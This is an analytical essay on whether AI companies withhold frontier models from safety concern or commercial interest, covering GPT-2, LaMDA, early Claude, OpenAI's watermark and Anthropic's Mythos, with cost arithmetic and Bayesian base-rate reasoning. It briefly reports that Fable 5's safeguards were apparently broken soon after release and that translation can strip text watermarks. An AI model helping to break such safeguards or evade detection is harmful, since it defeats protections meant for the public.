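The first recorded case is GPT-2, which predicted the next word well enough to write a plausible news story. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published a small version and withheld the full one, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). The company feared people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse.

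Many researchers objected when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019. Anima Anandkumar, who led machine learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hype and argued that openness had made progress in the field possible. Others complained that journalists had seen the model before scientists could check OpenAI's claims. Withholding the model also delayed others only briefly. In August two Brown University graduates published a replica of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

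OpenAI meanwhile released larger versions of the model in May and August and the full version on 5 November. It had asked outside groups to study the risks, and one found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. But OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It defended the delay as a trial of how laboratories might publish dangerous work responsibly.

OpenAI could not have known in February that the harm it feared would not appear, so the absence of harm doesn't show that the fear was insincere. The staged release and the outside studies are what we would expect from worried people, and a company that only wanted headlines could have skipped them. GPT-2 is therefore moderately good evidence of real concern, but it is no evidence of sacrifice, because OpenAI sold nothing at the time and lost no revenue. The attention may even have helped OpenAI, which opened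 itself to investors in March and took $1 billion from Microsoft in July.

OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to keep its next model, GPT-3, on its own computers and sell access to it, as it did in June 2020. It said that this let it stop misuse and that the sales would help pay for its research.

Google had a lot to lose by releasing a chatbot. In May 2021, eighteen months before ChatGPT came out, it presented LaMDA, which could hold an open-ended conversation, but did not let the public use it. The Wall Street Journal later reported that two of LaMDA's engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pushed for a release. Executives refused, at least once saying that the system did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. The two engineers left and founded Character.AI, a chatbot company. Parents later sued it over harm to their children, which suggests that the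 danger was real.

Google's leaders gave a more commercial reason after ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022. Jeff Dean, the head of its AI research, told staff that Google faced much more "reputational risk" than a small startup if its chatbot got facts wrong. Google also earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answered questions directly might have drawn people away from those advertisements.

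The caution did not last, and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. Bloomberg reported that employees who tested Bard had called it a liar, and that the head of Google's responsible AI group had overruled a risk review that found it was not ready. Google replied that it was still investing in the teams that apply its AI principles, and the head of the group said the decision had not been hers alone.

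If fear of harming users had been Google's main reason for withholding LaMDA, a rival's launch should not have changed the decision so quickly, since false answers from Google were as harmful in March 2023 as they had been a year before. Once everyone could use a similar chatbot, Google could fairly argue that withholding LaMDA no longer prevented misuse, but that argument is weaker for harm from Google's own errors. The episode fairly strongly supports the commercial explanation, particularly the view that Google was protecting its reputation.

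Anthropic's early case looks better. In March 2023 the company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research rather than release it to the public. It said it did not want to speed up the AI race by showing what such models could do, and that it began offering Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Even then, according to Vox, Anthropic approved each user of the first Claude, and the general public had to wait for Claude 2 in July 2023.

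In hindsight, Anthropic's delay looks extremely expensive. ChatGPT became a household name within weeks, and Anthropic could have released a similar product first. But nobody knew that in 2022, and even OpenAI, which launched ChatGPT as a research preview, did not expect a sensation. Anthropic was about a year old, had just raised $580 million, and had no sales operation. It probably expected to give up a modest amount of revenue and some fame. The explanation for the delay also comes mainly from Anthropic, which published it after ChatGPT's success had made the delay look noble.

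Still, the stated reason fits what Anthropic did, since it held the model back while a release would have moved the frontier and offered it once a release no longer would. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that the company's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that Anthropic would continue this practice by releasing only "second-best" models. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as ahead of its competitors. The 2022 decision is therefore moderate evidence for the safety explanation when Anthropic was a small company with little to lose, but much weaker evidence for the company it later became.

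### Safety promises with a price, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI's text watermark reverses the usual situation, because what the company withheld was a safety tool. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson designed it after joining OpenAI in 2022. A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability *p* and then drawing one at random. Aaronson's method replaces the random draw with a calculation. A secret key and the preceding few words fix a number *r* between 0 and 1 for each candidate, and the model picks the candidate with the highest value of

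*r*^(1/*p*)

Each word still comes up with probability *p*, so the text reads no worse. Someone with the key can recompute the numbers and see that the chosen words have suspiciously high values of *r*. The pattern is unmistakable over a long passage, but a few words are not enough to show it.

In August 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's tool for watermarking ChatGPT's text had been ready for about a year and was 99.9% effective on long enough texts. Nearly a third of the ChatGPT users OpenAI surveyed said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. In another survey that OpenAI commissioned, people around the world favoured a detection tool by four to one.

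OpenAI replied that the method was promising, but that anyone could defeat it by running the text through a translator or another model, and that it might stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language. These objections are real, but Google had begun to watermark Gemini's text that May despite the same weaknesses. The user survey shows that OpenAI had looked into the commercial cost, and the debate inside the company lasted about two years, which is a long time for a purely technical question. This is fairly strong evidence that commercial concerns at least contributed.

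In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Jan Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to research how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It pledged to give this work 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then, over four years. OpenAI's capacity was growing fast, so the pledge was less than a fifth of its future computing power, but it was still a large commitment to research that wasn't tied to a product.

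Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing half a dozen people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and had never come close to providing the 20%. Altman replied to Leike, "we have a lot more to do; we are committed to doing it". In August he described the pledge as at least 20% for safety efforts across the whole company. That promise is easier to keep because safety efforts can include work that any product needs before it goes on sale.

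Leike had fallen out with OpenAI, and the company published no figures that would settle the matter. But the reports agree with one another, and OpenAI did not rebut them with numbers, so they are strong evidence that it put product work ahead of a public safety pledge. Anthropic made no comparable pledge, and in a sample week in July 2026 only 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

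Anthropic made its main promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels and required stronger safeguards at each level. Anthropic would pause development if a model became too capable for the company's safeguards. By May 2025, it had already softened one part of the policy. It released Claude Opus 4 that month under the third level without having fully defined the fourth, which it had once promised to do first. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported the change, and an Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had replaced it.

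Since the larger change took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has consisted mainly of recommendations for the industry, a roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports with outside review, and an appendix on what the company will do in relation to its competitors. A review on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticizes the new policy for having no step that must stop an unsafe release. According to the review, Anthropic commits to holding back only if it is in the lead, and otherwise aims to match its rivals' protections.

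Anthropic gave two reasons. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the company left the higher levels largely undefined in 2023 because safeguards for models several generations away were hard to specify. The company also argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, that "could result in a world that is less safe".

Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* gives a blunter explanation, which is that the promise to pause became too expensive to keep. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise, and stopping development would have cost it little. By May 2026 its estimated value was $965 billion. The new policy also took effect on the day Anthropic's staff got an early version of Mythos Preview. That timing looks suspicious, although a rewrite of this size must have been in preparation long before then.

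A company that cared only about revenue would certainly have dropped the promise. One that sincerely thought pausing alone was useless might also have dropped it, or might have kept it as an example to others. Dropping the promise is therefore only modest evidence for the commercial explanation. It is more useful for predicting later decisions. Anthropic has said publicly that its restraint depends on what its competitors do, so we should expect it to hold back a model mainly when it believes nobody else has one like it.

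### A rate for AI companies

Few of these episodes would count as chances to make a large sacrifice by the standard applied to ordinary companies. OpenAI had no sales to lose over GPT-2, and Anthropic could not foresee in 2022 what Claude might have earned. The clearest candidates are the watermark and the promised computing power, and according to the available accounts, OpenAI declined to make the sacrifice in both cases.

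Two refusals don't suggest that AI companies often accept such losses, but they are too few to rule it out. Even if companies accepted them half the time, there would be a one in four chance that they would refuse both times.

The structural differences justify a rate somewhat above the ordinary range. Founders who can't be outvoted and have pledged to give away most of their shares are freer to accept a loss than the directors whom Bebchuk and colleagues studied. Competition and fixed costs make it harder to accept one, and both have grown. A rate between 5% and 20% seems defensible for the leading AI companies, with the top of the range only for a company whose founders or trustees could overrule commercial pressure and would want to. Someone who thinks Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023 showed that commercial pressure wins such conflicts would keep to the range for ordinary companies.

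## What does it cost an AI company to withhold a model?

The range of 5% to 20% applies only to decisions that would cost a company enough for its shareholders to notice, so a sceptic who relies on it first has to show that withholding the model was that expensive. Counting everything the new model would have earned can greatly overstate the cost, because a company short of chips would have had to give up other revenue to serve the model.

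### Why scarce chips lower the cost

Ben Thompson argued in Stratechery in April 2026 that an AI company's main cost in serving a model is the opportunity cost of compute, the revenue that the same chips could have earned elsewhere. He compared this with a factory, which uses up raw material on each extra item and so won't sell for less than the material costs. An AI company has hardly any costs of this kind.

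Thompson's example is Microsoft, whose cloud business, Azure, grew more slowly than investors expected even though customers wanted more capacity. Amy Hood, the finance chief, explained that Microsoft had given many of its new chips to its own products and researchers, and that Azure's growth would have passed 40% if it had received all of them. Microsoft put its own software first because it expected to earn more from software customers over time.

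If all of a company's chips are busy, it can serve a new AI model only by taking chips away from its old ones. Withholding the new model then costs the company the difference between what those chips would have earned running it and what they earn running the old models. If the company has idle chips, it can serve the new model without taking any from the old ones, so withholding it forgoes nearly all the extra money that customers would have spent.

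### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a company's old model earns $10 for every hour that one chip spends serving it. The company could sell its new model at five times the old price per token (a word or part of a word, the unit in which AI companies bill). The new model needs *k* times as much chip time per token, so in an hour each chip produces 1/*k* as many tokens, and each token earns five times as much:

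revenue per chip-hour with the new model = $10 × 5/*k*

| Chip time per token, compared with the old model (*k*) | Revenue per chip-hour with the new model | Effect of withholding, per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | $25.00 | Forgoes $15.00 |
| 4 times | $12.50 | Forgoes $2.50 |
| 5 times | $10.00 | None |
| 8 times | $6.25 | Saves $3.75 |

At *k* = 2, a company that withholds the model gives up 1.5 times the old revenue on every chip-hour that would have switched to the new model. If it has 100,000 chips and half of them would have switched, it gives up $18 million in revenue a day, or about $1.6 billion over three months. At *k* = 5, it gives up nothing, no matter how many customers want the model.

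The company also sets the price, so a high *k* doesn't by itself make withholding free. A model that needs five times the chip time is still worth selling if enough customers will pay ten times the price. But subscribers on a flat fee pay nothing extra for the new model. At *k* = 2, a chip-hour switched to serving them the new model earns half as much as before, which is why Thompson thought offering Mythos on subscription plans would be especially costly.

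For Mythos Preview, the price multiple was in fact five. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, against $5 and $25 for Opus, its best model on general sale. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026), an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis, states that Mythos had a higher profit margin than Opus. If so, *k* was below five and withholding the model did forgo revenue.

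The cost of withholding a model depends on gross margins, the share of revenue left after paying for the computing that serves customers. Nishball and colleagues put Anthropic's gross margin at over 70%. Suppose, as a guess, that Opus earned 70% and Mythos would have earned 80%. A dollar of computing would then bring in $3.33 with Opus and $5 with Mythos, so *k* would be about 3.3. By withholding Mythos, Anthropic would give up extra revenue equal to half of what Opus brings in on each chip-hour.

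These are outside estimates, and SemiAnalysis was an unusually keen customer. It was spending on Claude at a rate of almost $11 million a year, and said it would pay $150 and $750 for a faster version of Mythos. The calculation depends on how many companies were willing to pay that much, and there were probably few.

A company may also expect *k* to fall within months, which would give it a commercial reason to wait. Nishball and colleagues report that better software alone let the same chips produce about 14 times as many tokens from one open model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* announced prices of $10 and $50 in June, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* listed $8 and $40 by November. Competition can also lower prices, so these figures don't show what Mythos Preview cost to serve in April.

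Withholding a model has become more expensive as AI companies' margins have improved. According to *Revenue per megawatt*, a post on an investor's blog, Anthropic spent $1.94 on computing for every dollar of revenue in 2024. A popular new model could have increased its losses that year, so delaying one might have cost almost nothing, although investors might have welcomed the growth from a release. The post also quotes a more recent estimate by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis that Anthropic earned as much as $50 million per megawatt of computing that cost $10 million to $15 million. At those margins, a delay in 2026 could mean giving up significant profit.

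### Protection from copying

Restricting a model may also protect the company's prices by making the model harder to distil. A rival that distils a model may publish the result for anyone to run. Thompson considers such open models, now mainly Chinese, the real long-run competition for Anthropic and OpenAI. These models give customers a cheaper alternative and a reason to buy or rent their own chips, which makes chips more expensive for the leading companies.

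If a company holds a model back for three months, its rivals start copying it through distillation three months later, but the company also starts selling it three months later. The delay benefits the company only if it can use the model profitably in the meantime, for example by charging a few trusted customers a high price or by using the model in its own research.

Open models have also taken less business from the leading companies than this argument suggests. Nishball and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that Kimi K2.6, an open model that cost $0.95 and $4, put very little pressure on the price of Opus. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) infers that switching is expensive for customers, because many of them keep paying several times the price of an open model. Kimi K2.6's successor, Kimi K3, reached the frontier but offered no clear saving over rival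 models once its speed and token use were taken into account. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, is one of the three laboratories that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude. If even a strong open model has little effect on prices, a few months' protection from copying is probably worth much less than a few months of sales.

Filtering requests is also a cheaper defence against copying than withholding the model. When Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale, it added a filter that sends suspected distillation requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. A rival that spreads its questions over thousands of fake accounts may get past the filter, so restricting access to known organisations is still safer. Anthropic also gives a safety reason for the filter, which is that copies of a dangerous model could circulate without safeguards. The threat of copying can explain why a company screens its customers, but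 it is a weak reason to turn most of them away.

### Gains and losses outside the formula

The formula covers only the revenue from each chip-hour. It leaves out the revenue lost when customers switch to a rival's better model and stop paying for the old one. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), an interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang, Amodei said that Anthropic had never relied on customers finding it hard to leave. If switching is in fact hard, fewer customers will leave during a short delay, but those who do will be harder to win back, so the loss of market share can outlast the delay.

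The company also learns less about how people use the model, what they would pay for and where the model fails. A limited release provides some of this information, but from a narrow group. Anthropic loses less than it might, because it says it won't train new models on the business traffic it retains from Mythos-class models.

Publicity can offset some of these losses. Rolfes and Zabelin (2026) used the phrase "When withholding is the product" in *Mythos*, a note for investors from the data firm PitchBook. *Jevons to Veblen*, another post on the same investor's blog, raises the possibility that the most powerful models could become Veblen goods, which people want more as the price rises, like front-row concert tickets. But a general release of Mythos would also have attracted publicity, so only the additional attention counts as a gain from withholding. The price of Mythos-class models also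 fell by more than half in two months, which makes a plan to sell them as luxuries seem unlikely.

Withholding a model can also spare a company the consequences of a bad release, including lawsuits and government action. Thompson, who came to think Anthropic's caution over Mythos was justified, wrote in Stratechery that someone had apparently broken through Fable 5's safeguards shortly after its release. The government directive that took both models offline came within days of the launch. A company that foresaw such trouble would have a financial reason to wait even if it didn't care about the harm. That reason is strongest when the model is most dangerous, so it is hard to separate from concern about safety.

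A limited release also costs money, though it can cost less than the announced figures. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, valued at the list price. If *k* was 5, Anthropic would have earned $100 million by running the old models on the same chips, but if *k* was 2, it would have earned only $40 million. Anthropic also donated $4 million in cash to groups that support open-source software.

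Amodei said in the Bloomberg interview that withholding Mythos had hurt Anthropic commercially. He has an interest in presenting the decision as a sacrifice, and his remark could describe a small loss or a large one.

### Rationing by price

A shortage of chips can explain why an AI company sells less of a new model, but not why it would care what customers do with it. To reduce demand or ration supply, the company can raise the price, limit how much each customer buys, keep a waiting list, or exclude a model that needs a lot of computing power from its flat-fee plans. None of these measures requires it to ask how customers will use the model.

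Anthropic restricted what customers could do with Mythos Preview. Its partners received the model to find and fix weaknesses in important software, for example by testing whether their own systems could be broken into. Anthropic also said a wider release would require better safeguards against dangerous outputs, and did not mention chips as a condition.

The June release is a better test because Anthropic limited capacity and permitted uses separately. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model at the same price, so an hour of either takes the same chips and earns the same revenue. Anyone could buy Fable 5, which passes requests about hacking to Opus 4.8. Only selected organisations could use Mythos 5, which lacks that restriction. A shortage of chips can't explain this difference in access, but fear of lawsuits or regulators could.

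Anthropic rationed Fable 5 in ordinary ways to manage the demand for chips. Customers who paid by use had full access from the first day. Subscribers were to have it at no extra cost for two weeks, then pay by use until Anthropic had enough capacity to include it in subscriptions again. Anthropic could have done something similar in April, though it had fewer chips then and might have had to charge much more.

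A sceptic can reply that high prices and quotas anger existing customers. When Anthropic limited use at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own usage limits, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Nishball and colleagues thought Anthropic was already alienating customers by requiring a subscription of at least $100 a month for its programming tool and by blocking outside software that connected to Claude. Customers may resent a company less for being cautious than for offering a model they can't afford. On this view, a company might announce limits on dangerous uses as a more respectable way to reduce demand.

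The reply is convincing for subscribers, who expect their plan to include the newest model and would notice if older ones became slower. It is less convincing for businesses that pay by use. Until November 2025, Anthropic charged three times as much for Opus, and it later sold a faster version at six times the regular price. Adding an expensive model takes nothing away from existing customers as long as the company doesn't move too many chips to it. Fear of angering customers doesn't explain why Anthropic would refuse a drug company that wanted Mythos for research and would pay the same price as the security partners.

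A chip shortage can explain a restriction only until the company can get more chips. Amodei told Bloomberg that this "might just take a month or two". He had reason to reassure customers, but a company that earns several times what it spends on computing can outbid most others for chips. It may still choose to wait. Axios reports that Amodei would rather lose some customers for a while than risk bankruptcy by buying more capacity than demand supports. The whole industry may also run short. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, plausibly faster than supply, but calls its figures highly uncertain. A shortage at one company is therefore a plausible reason for a delay of a few months, but a weaker one for a restriction that lasts a year.

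### How delay and rivals change the cost

Withholding a model costs a company roughly nothing when its chips are all busy, its customers would pay only about *k* times the old price, and no rival has a comparable model. Withholding becomes profitable if customers would pay less than that, or if the company can sell to a few buyers at a high price while avoiding an expensive scandal. It costs the company money from the first day if the company has idle chips or if many customers would pay well above *k* times the old price.

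Each day of withholding a model usually costs more as the delay grows, because new chips arrive and customers lose patience. The delay also shortens the time in which the company can sell the model as its best. If the company replaces its best model every six months, for example, a three-month delay cuts that time in half.

Strong rivals add to the cost of withholding a model. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that keep improving a technology until they choose to stop, while each advance risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If one firm stops, the other continues as long as further progress raises its profits faster, in percentage terms, than it adds to the risk of disaster. The paper assumes that a rival's progress never weakens the incentive to continue, which implies that two competing firms push the technology at least as far as a monopolist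 would.

Their model is about developing a technology, and a firm that stops developing can keep selling what it has already built. But the comparison with a monopolist is still useful for decisions about release. A company with no close rival can expect many customers to wait, so it loses less by delaying. Once a rival offers a similar model, those customers can leave. Withholding then also prevents less harm, because people who want to misuse such a model can get the rival's.

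Withholding a model is easiest for a company that is well ahead of its competitors, whether it fears harm or cares only about money. If the leader's chips are all in use, a pause of a few weeks may cost it so little that the base rate of companies making large sacrifices is irrelevant. That base rate applies much better to a company that withholds a model for many months, after it has enough chips to serve the model and a competitor has started selling a similar one.

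## How should the prior and the particular case be combined?

The estimate should start from the fact that companies rarely accept large losses, but the facts of a particular case can change that estimate a lot. An AI company can have a safety motive and a commercial one at the same time, so the calculation has to allow for both.

### A calculation with two motives

Suppose a company has finished a model that its staff think may be dangerous. A motive is sufficient if it alone would lead the company to withhold the model. In this example, a sufficient safety motive has a prior of 0.10, which lies within the 5% to 20% range for AI companies, and a sufficient commercial motive has a prior of 0.40. Assume the two are independent, meaning that the presence of one doesn't change the chance of the other. A company with either sufficient motive withholds the model. A company with neither still does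 so 2% of the time, for instance because a government pressures it. These numbers are illustrative, and no study supports the 0.40.

Of 10,000 companies in this position, 1,000 would have the safety motive, and 400 of those would have the commercial motive too.

| Sufficient motives | Companies | Companies that withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 400 | 400 |
| Safety only | 600 | 600 |
| Commercial only | 3,600 | 3,600 |
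| Neither | 5,400 | 108 |
| Total | 10,000 | 4,708 |

Of the 4,708 companies that withhold, 1,000, or 21%, have a sufficient safety motive. Learning that a company withholds therefore raises the probability of the safety motive from 0.10 to 0.21, and that of the commercial motive from 0.40 to 0.85.

If a leaked memo then proves the commercial motive, the 4,000 companies in the first and third rows remain, and 400 of them also have the safety motive. The probability of the safety motive falls back to its starting value of 0.10, not to zero. If we instead learn that the company had no commercial motive, 708 companies remain, 600 of them with the safety motive, so its probability rises to 0.85.

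The likelihood ratios show why the same decision can mean so much or so little. A company with the safety motive always withholds. A company without it does so 41.2% of the time, because 40% have the commercial motive and 2% of the other 60% withhold anyway. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.412, or about 2.4. Once we know that the commercial motive was present, the company would have withheld the model with or without the safety motive, so the ratio is 1 and the decision tells us nothing about safety. Once we know that it was absent, the ratio is 1/0.02:

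posterior odds = (1 to 9) × 50 = 5.6 to 1, a probability of 0.85

The fall from 0.21 to 0.10 is an example of explaining away, in which one cause of an event becomes less probable when we find another sufficient cause. *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another* (Khemlani and Oppenheimer, 2010) illustrates this with a wet lawn. You see the wet grass and assume that your new sprinklers came on, then read that it rained overnight and become less confident that they did. The rain removes your reason for thinking the sprinklers worked, but it isn't evidence that they failed. Similarly, finding a commercial reason for withholding a model cancels the support that the decision gave the safety explanation, but doesn't refute that explanation. A critic who wants to argue for a probability below the prior needs other evidence.

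These figures measure whether a motive was present, not whether it produced the decision. *Counterfactual diagnosis* (2019) makes the same distinction in medicine, separating the probability that a patient has a disease from the probability that the disease caused the symptoms. In the 400 companies with both motives, removing either one would not change the decision, so neither is the sole cause.

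### Changing the priors

Readers who dislike the starting figures can substitute their own. If *s* and *c* are the priors for the safety and commercial motives, the probability of the safety motive after the company withholds is

*s* / [1 − 0.98 × (1 − *s*) × (1 − *c*)]

| Prior: safety | Prior: commercial | After withholding | Commercial motive confirmed | Commercial motive ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
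| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

Two people who start with priors of 0.05 and 0.20 still disagree after the company withholds the model, but both should end above 0.7 if they become convinced that it had no sufficient commercial motive. The prior for the commercial motive matters only until we know whether the company had that motive.

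The last column is uncertain because it depends heavily on the 2%. If companies with neither motive withheld 10% of the time, ruling out a commercial motive would raise the probability of a safety motive to only 0.53. Ruling out a commercial motive is also hard because there are at least six possible ones. A company with plenty of chips, for example, may still have withheld a model to avoid a lawsuit.

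### When the motives are linked

Assuming that the two motives are independent is convenient, but they probably are not. A more dangerous model is also more likely to bring lawsuits and government action, so the same facts can give a company both motives. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 companies with the safety motive also have the commercial one, instead of 400, while the overall priors stay the same. The probability of the safety motive is then 0.23 once we know that a company withheld its model, and 0.20 once we also confirm the commercial motive. Confirming the commercial motive hardly explains away the safety motive, because a company's fear of lawsuits is also evidence that its model was dangerous.

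The two motives can also be negatively correlated. The companies most focused on revenue may be the most likely to hold a model back for commercial advantage and the least likely to do so for safety. If only 200 of the 1,000 have both motives, confirming the commercial motive lowers the probability of the safety motive to 0.05, half its prior. Khemlani and Oppenheimer reserve "discounting" for a fall below the starting level and call a return to that level "explaining away", though they note that many psychologists use the terms interchangeably.

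Everything so far also assumes that either motive alone is enough for a company to withhold a model. The economists Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen point out in their survey *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) that the inference can reverse when an effect needs both causes. *Qualitative Propagation and Scenario-based Explanation of Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of a fire, which needs both an ignition source and something flammable. Finding the ignition source after a fire makes you more confident that there was flammable material.

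Which pattern applies to a company depends on how it makes decisions. If the head of safety and the finance chief can each veto a release, either one's worry is enough. If the chief executive will hold a model back only when both of them ask, both worries are necessary. For this second kind of company, suppose the priors are still 0.10 for a safety worry and 0.40 for a commercial one, and that a company without both worries still has a 2% chance of withholding. The probability of a safety worry would then be 0.70 after the company withholds. It would rise to 0.85 if we confirmed the commercial worry and drop to 0.10 if we ruled that worry out.

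The leaked memo makes it more likely that the staff were sincerely worried about safety, but it also shows that their worry would not have stopped the release without commercial reasons. This gives the company's defenders little support, because it means that the worry would not have led the company to withhold the model against its commercial interests.

### The base rate cuts both ways

In the main example, companies withhold 47% of their models. Real companies release nearly all of theirs, because they pay for their chips by selling new models. A prior of 0.40 for a sufficient commercial motive is therefore far too high for frontier models in general. The sceptic is right that companies seldom give up money for ethical reasons, but they also seldom withhold their best product for commercial ones.

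The example's result changes little if all its rates are similarly lower. If the priors are 0.01 for the safety motive and 0.04 for the commercial motive, and companies with neither motive withhold 0.2% of models, companies withhold about 5% of models overall. The probability of a safety motive after a company withholds a model is then 0.19, close to the original 0.21. If the commercial motive's prior is also 0.01, that probability rises to 0.46. The result depends mainly on how the two priors compare, so a low prior for the safety motive isn't enough on its own to support a sceptic's case.

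*Two base rates, two weights* (Shavit, 2026) describes a similar pair of corrections. People learning which signs predict which outcomes have to allow for how common the outcome is and, separately, for how common the sign is. Here, the outcome is a sufficient safety motive and the sign is a withheld model. Both are rare, and the rarity of the sign makes it more informative. Shavit's proposal that people weigh the two corrections separately is untested, but the corrections themselves follow from ordinary probability.

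A sceptic can fairly answer that the right comparison is with expensive models at companies short of chips, where a commercial reason to wait is much more common. It is equally fair to narrow the comparison to models that can do unusual harm when setting the prior for a safety reason. Someone who uses the details of the case to raise one prior but sets the other from a general impression of big business will get whatever answer they began with.

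### Neglecting the base rate and trusting it too much

The standard demonstration of base-rate neglect is the cab problem, which Maya Bar-Hillel analysed in 1980. A cab hits someone at night in a city where 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says the cab was blue. Many people put the chance that it was blue at 80%. But in 100 such accidents, the witness would correctly report 12 blue cabs and mistake 17 green ones for blue, so the chance is 12 in 29, or about 41%. Someone who reads an alarming safety document and concludes that fear must explain the company's decision makes the same mistake of ignoring the base rate.

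People may do better when they understand how the misleading evidence arises. Ambuehl and colleagues cite an experiment on a similar problem about breast cancer screening, in which people were less prone to neglect the base rate when the researchers explained that harmless cysts cause false alarms. The equivalent here would be to explain how a company that was only short of chips could come to publish the same warning.

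The opposite error is to keep to the base rate whatever the evidence. Psychologists call this conservatism, and Shavit notes that it could come from giving the prior too much weight or the evidence too little. A sceptic who starts at 5%, accepts that a company had no commercial reason to withhold its model, and stays at 5% is ignoring evidence with a likelihood ratio of 50, which should raise their estimate to 72%. They may reasonably doubt that anyone can rule out every commercial reason, but then they should say how much doubt they have and raise their estimate by a correspondingly smaller amount.

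The same person can make both errors. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If the pattern holds for judgements about companies, the public will read too much into a frightening announcement, which a company would publish whether its motive was safety or commercial, and too little into an act that only a company worried about safety would take.

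### Discounting and augmenting

Kelley (1973), in *The processes of causal attribution*, brought together psychological research on how ordinary people explain what others do. Under the discounting principle, we give a cause less credit for an event when other plausible causes are also present. Under the augmenting principle, we give a cause more credit when something was working against the event. For example, if a person acts despite a risk or sacrifice, we infer that they had a strong reason.

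The case for Anthropic's sincerity is based on augmenting. Wiblin argues that Anthropic was losing billions by not releasing Mythos, and treats that cost as a sign of how seriously it took the danger. The inference is sound in principle, though a high cost also reduces the number of companies that withhold for safety. Suppose that among 1,000 companies with no commercial motive, 100 have a safety motive strong enough to make them withhold, and 18 of the rest withhold anyway. If withholding became much more expensive, perhaps only 50 companies would still be worried enough to do it, and the 18 might shrink to about 5. The probability that a company that withholds has a sufficient safety motive would then rise from 0.85 to 0.91.

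The argument fails if withholding the model did not cost the company sales. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Wiblin does not consider whether Anthropic was building excitement for a model that was not ready. If so, Anthropic had no sales to lose yet. Augmenting the prior therefore requires an estimate of what the company gave up, and the total that customers might have spent is a poor estimate when chips are scarce.

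People do not apply either principle reliably. Fischhoff and Shaklee (1977), in *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution*, found that mentioning a second possible cause did not change how likely people thought it was that the first had played a part. Their estimate fell only when they learned that the second cause had definitely influenced the event. By the calculation above, even a possible second cause should lower the estimate. Raising the prior for the commercial motive from 0.40 to 0.80 lowers the probability of the safety motive from 0.21 to 0.12, without any proof that the commercial motive played a part.

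Rosenfield and Stephan (1977), in *When discounting fails*, showed students a video of a man called Bob shouting insults at another member of a discussion group. The students had already read about two possible causes, Bob's character and how the group felt about open hostility. What they had read about each cause affected how much they blamed that cause but not the other, so they neither discounted nor augmented. A second experiment, in which each student read about only one cause, suggested that people adjust their view of a cause only when they have no prior information about it. These were small studies of students judging a stranger, but the results fit how people with settled opinions of an AI company tend to react to news about its chip supply.

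In other experiments, people do discount, but usually by less than probability theory requires, according to Ambuehl and colleagues. The way researchers ask the question also matters. Khemlani and Oppenheimer report a criticism of studies that gave people a single scale, with the person at one end and the situation at the other. On such a scale, people can't rate one cause higher without rating the other lower, even if they think both were at work. Asking "Was it safety or money?" has the same fault, so it is better to ask for a separate probability for each motive. The two probabilities can add up to more than 100%.

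### Honest shopkeepers

Immanuel Kant discussed mixed motives in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), using the example of a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that even a child can buy from him safely. This does not show that the shopkeeper acts from a principle of honesty, because a reputation for fair dealing is good for trade. Kant thought that an honest act done only out of self-interest had no moral worth, even though duty required it.

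One such shopkeeper might be willing to cheat the child if he were sure that nobody would find out, and another might not. Their accounts look identical as long as honesty is profitable, so to tell them apart we have to ask what each would do if it stopped being profitable.

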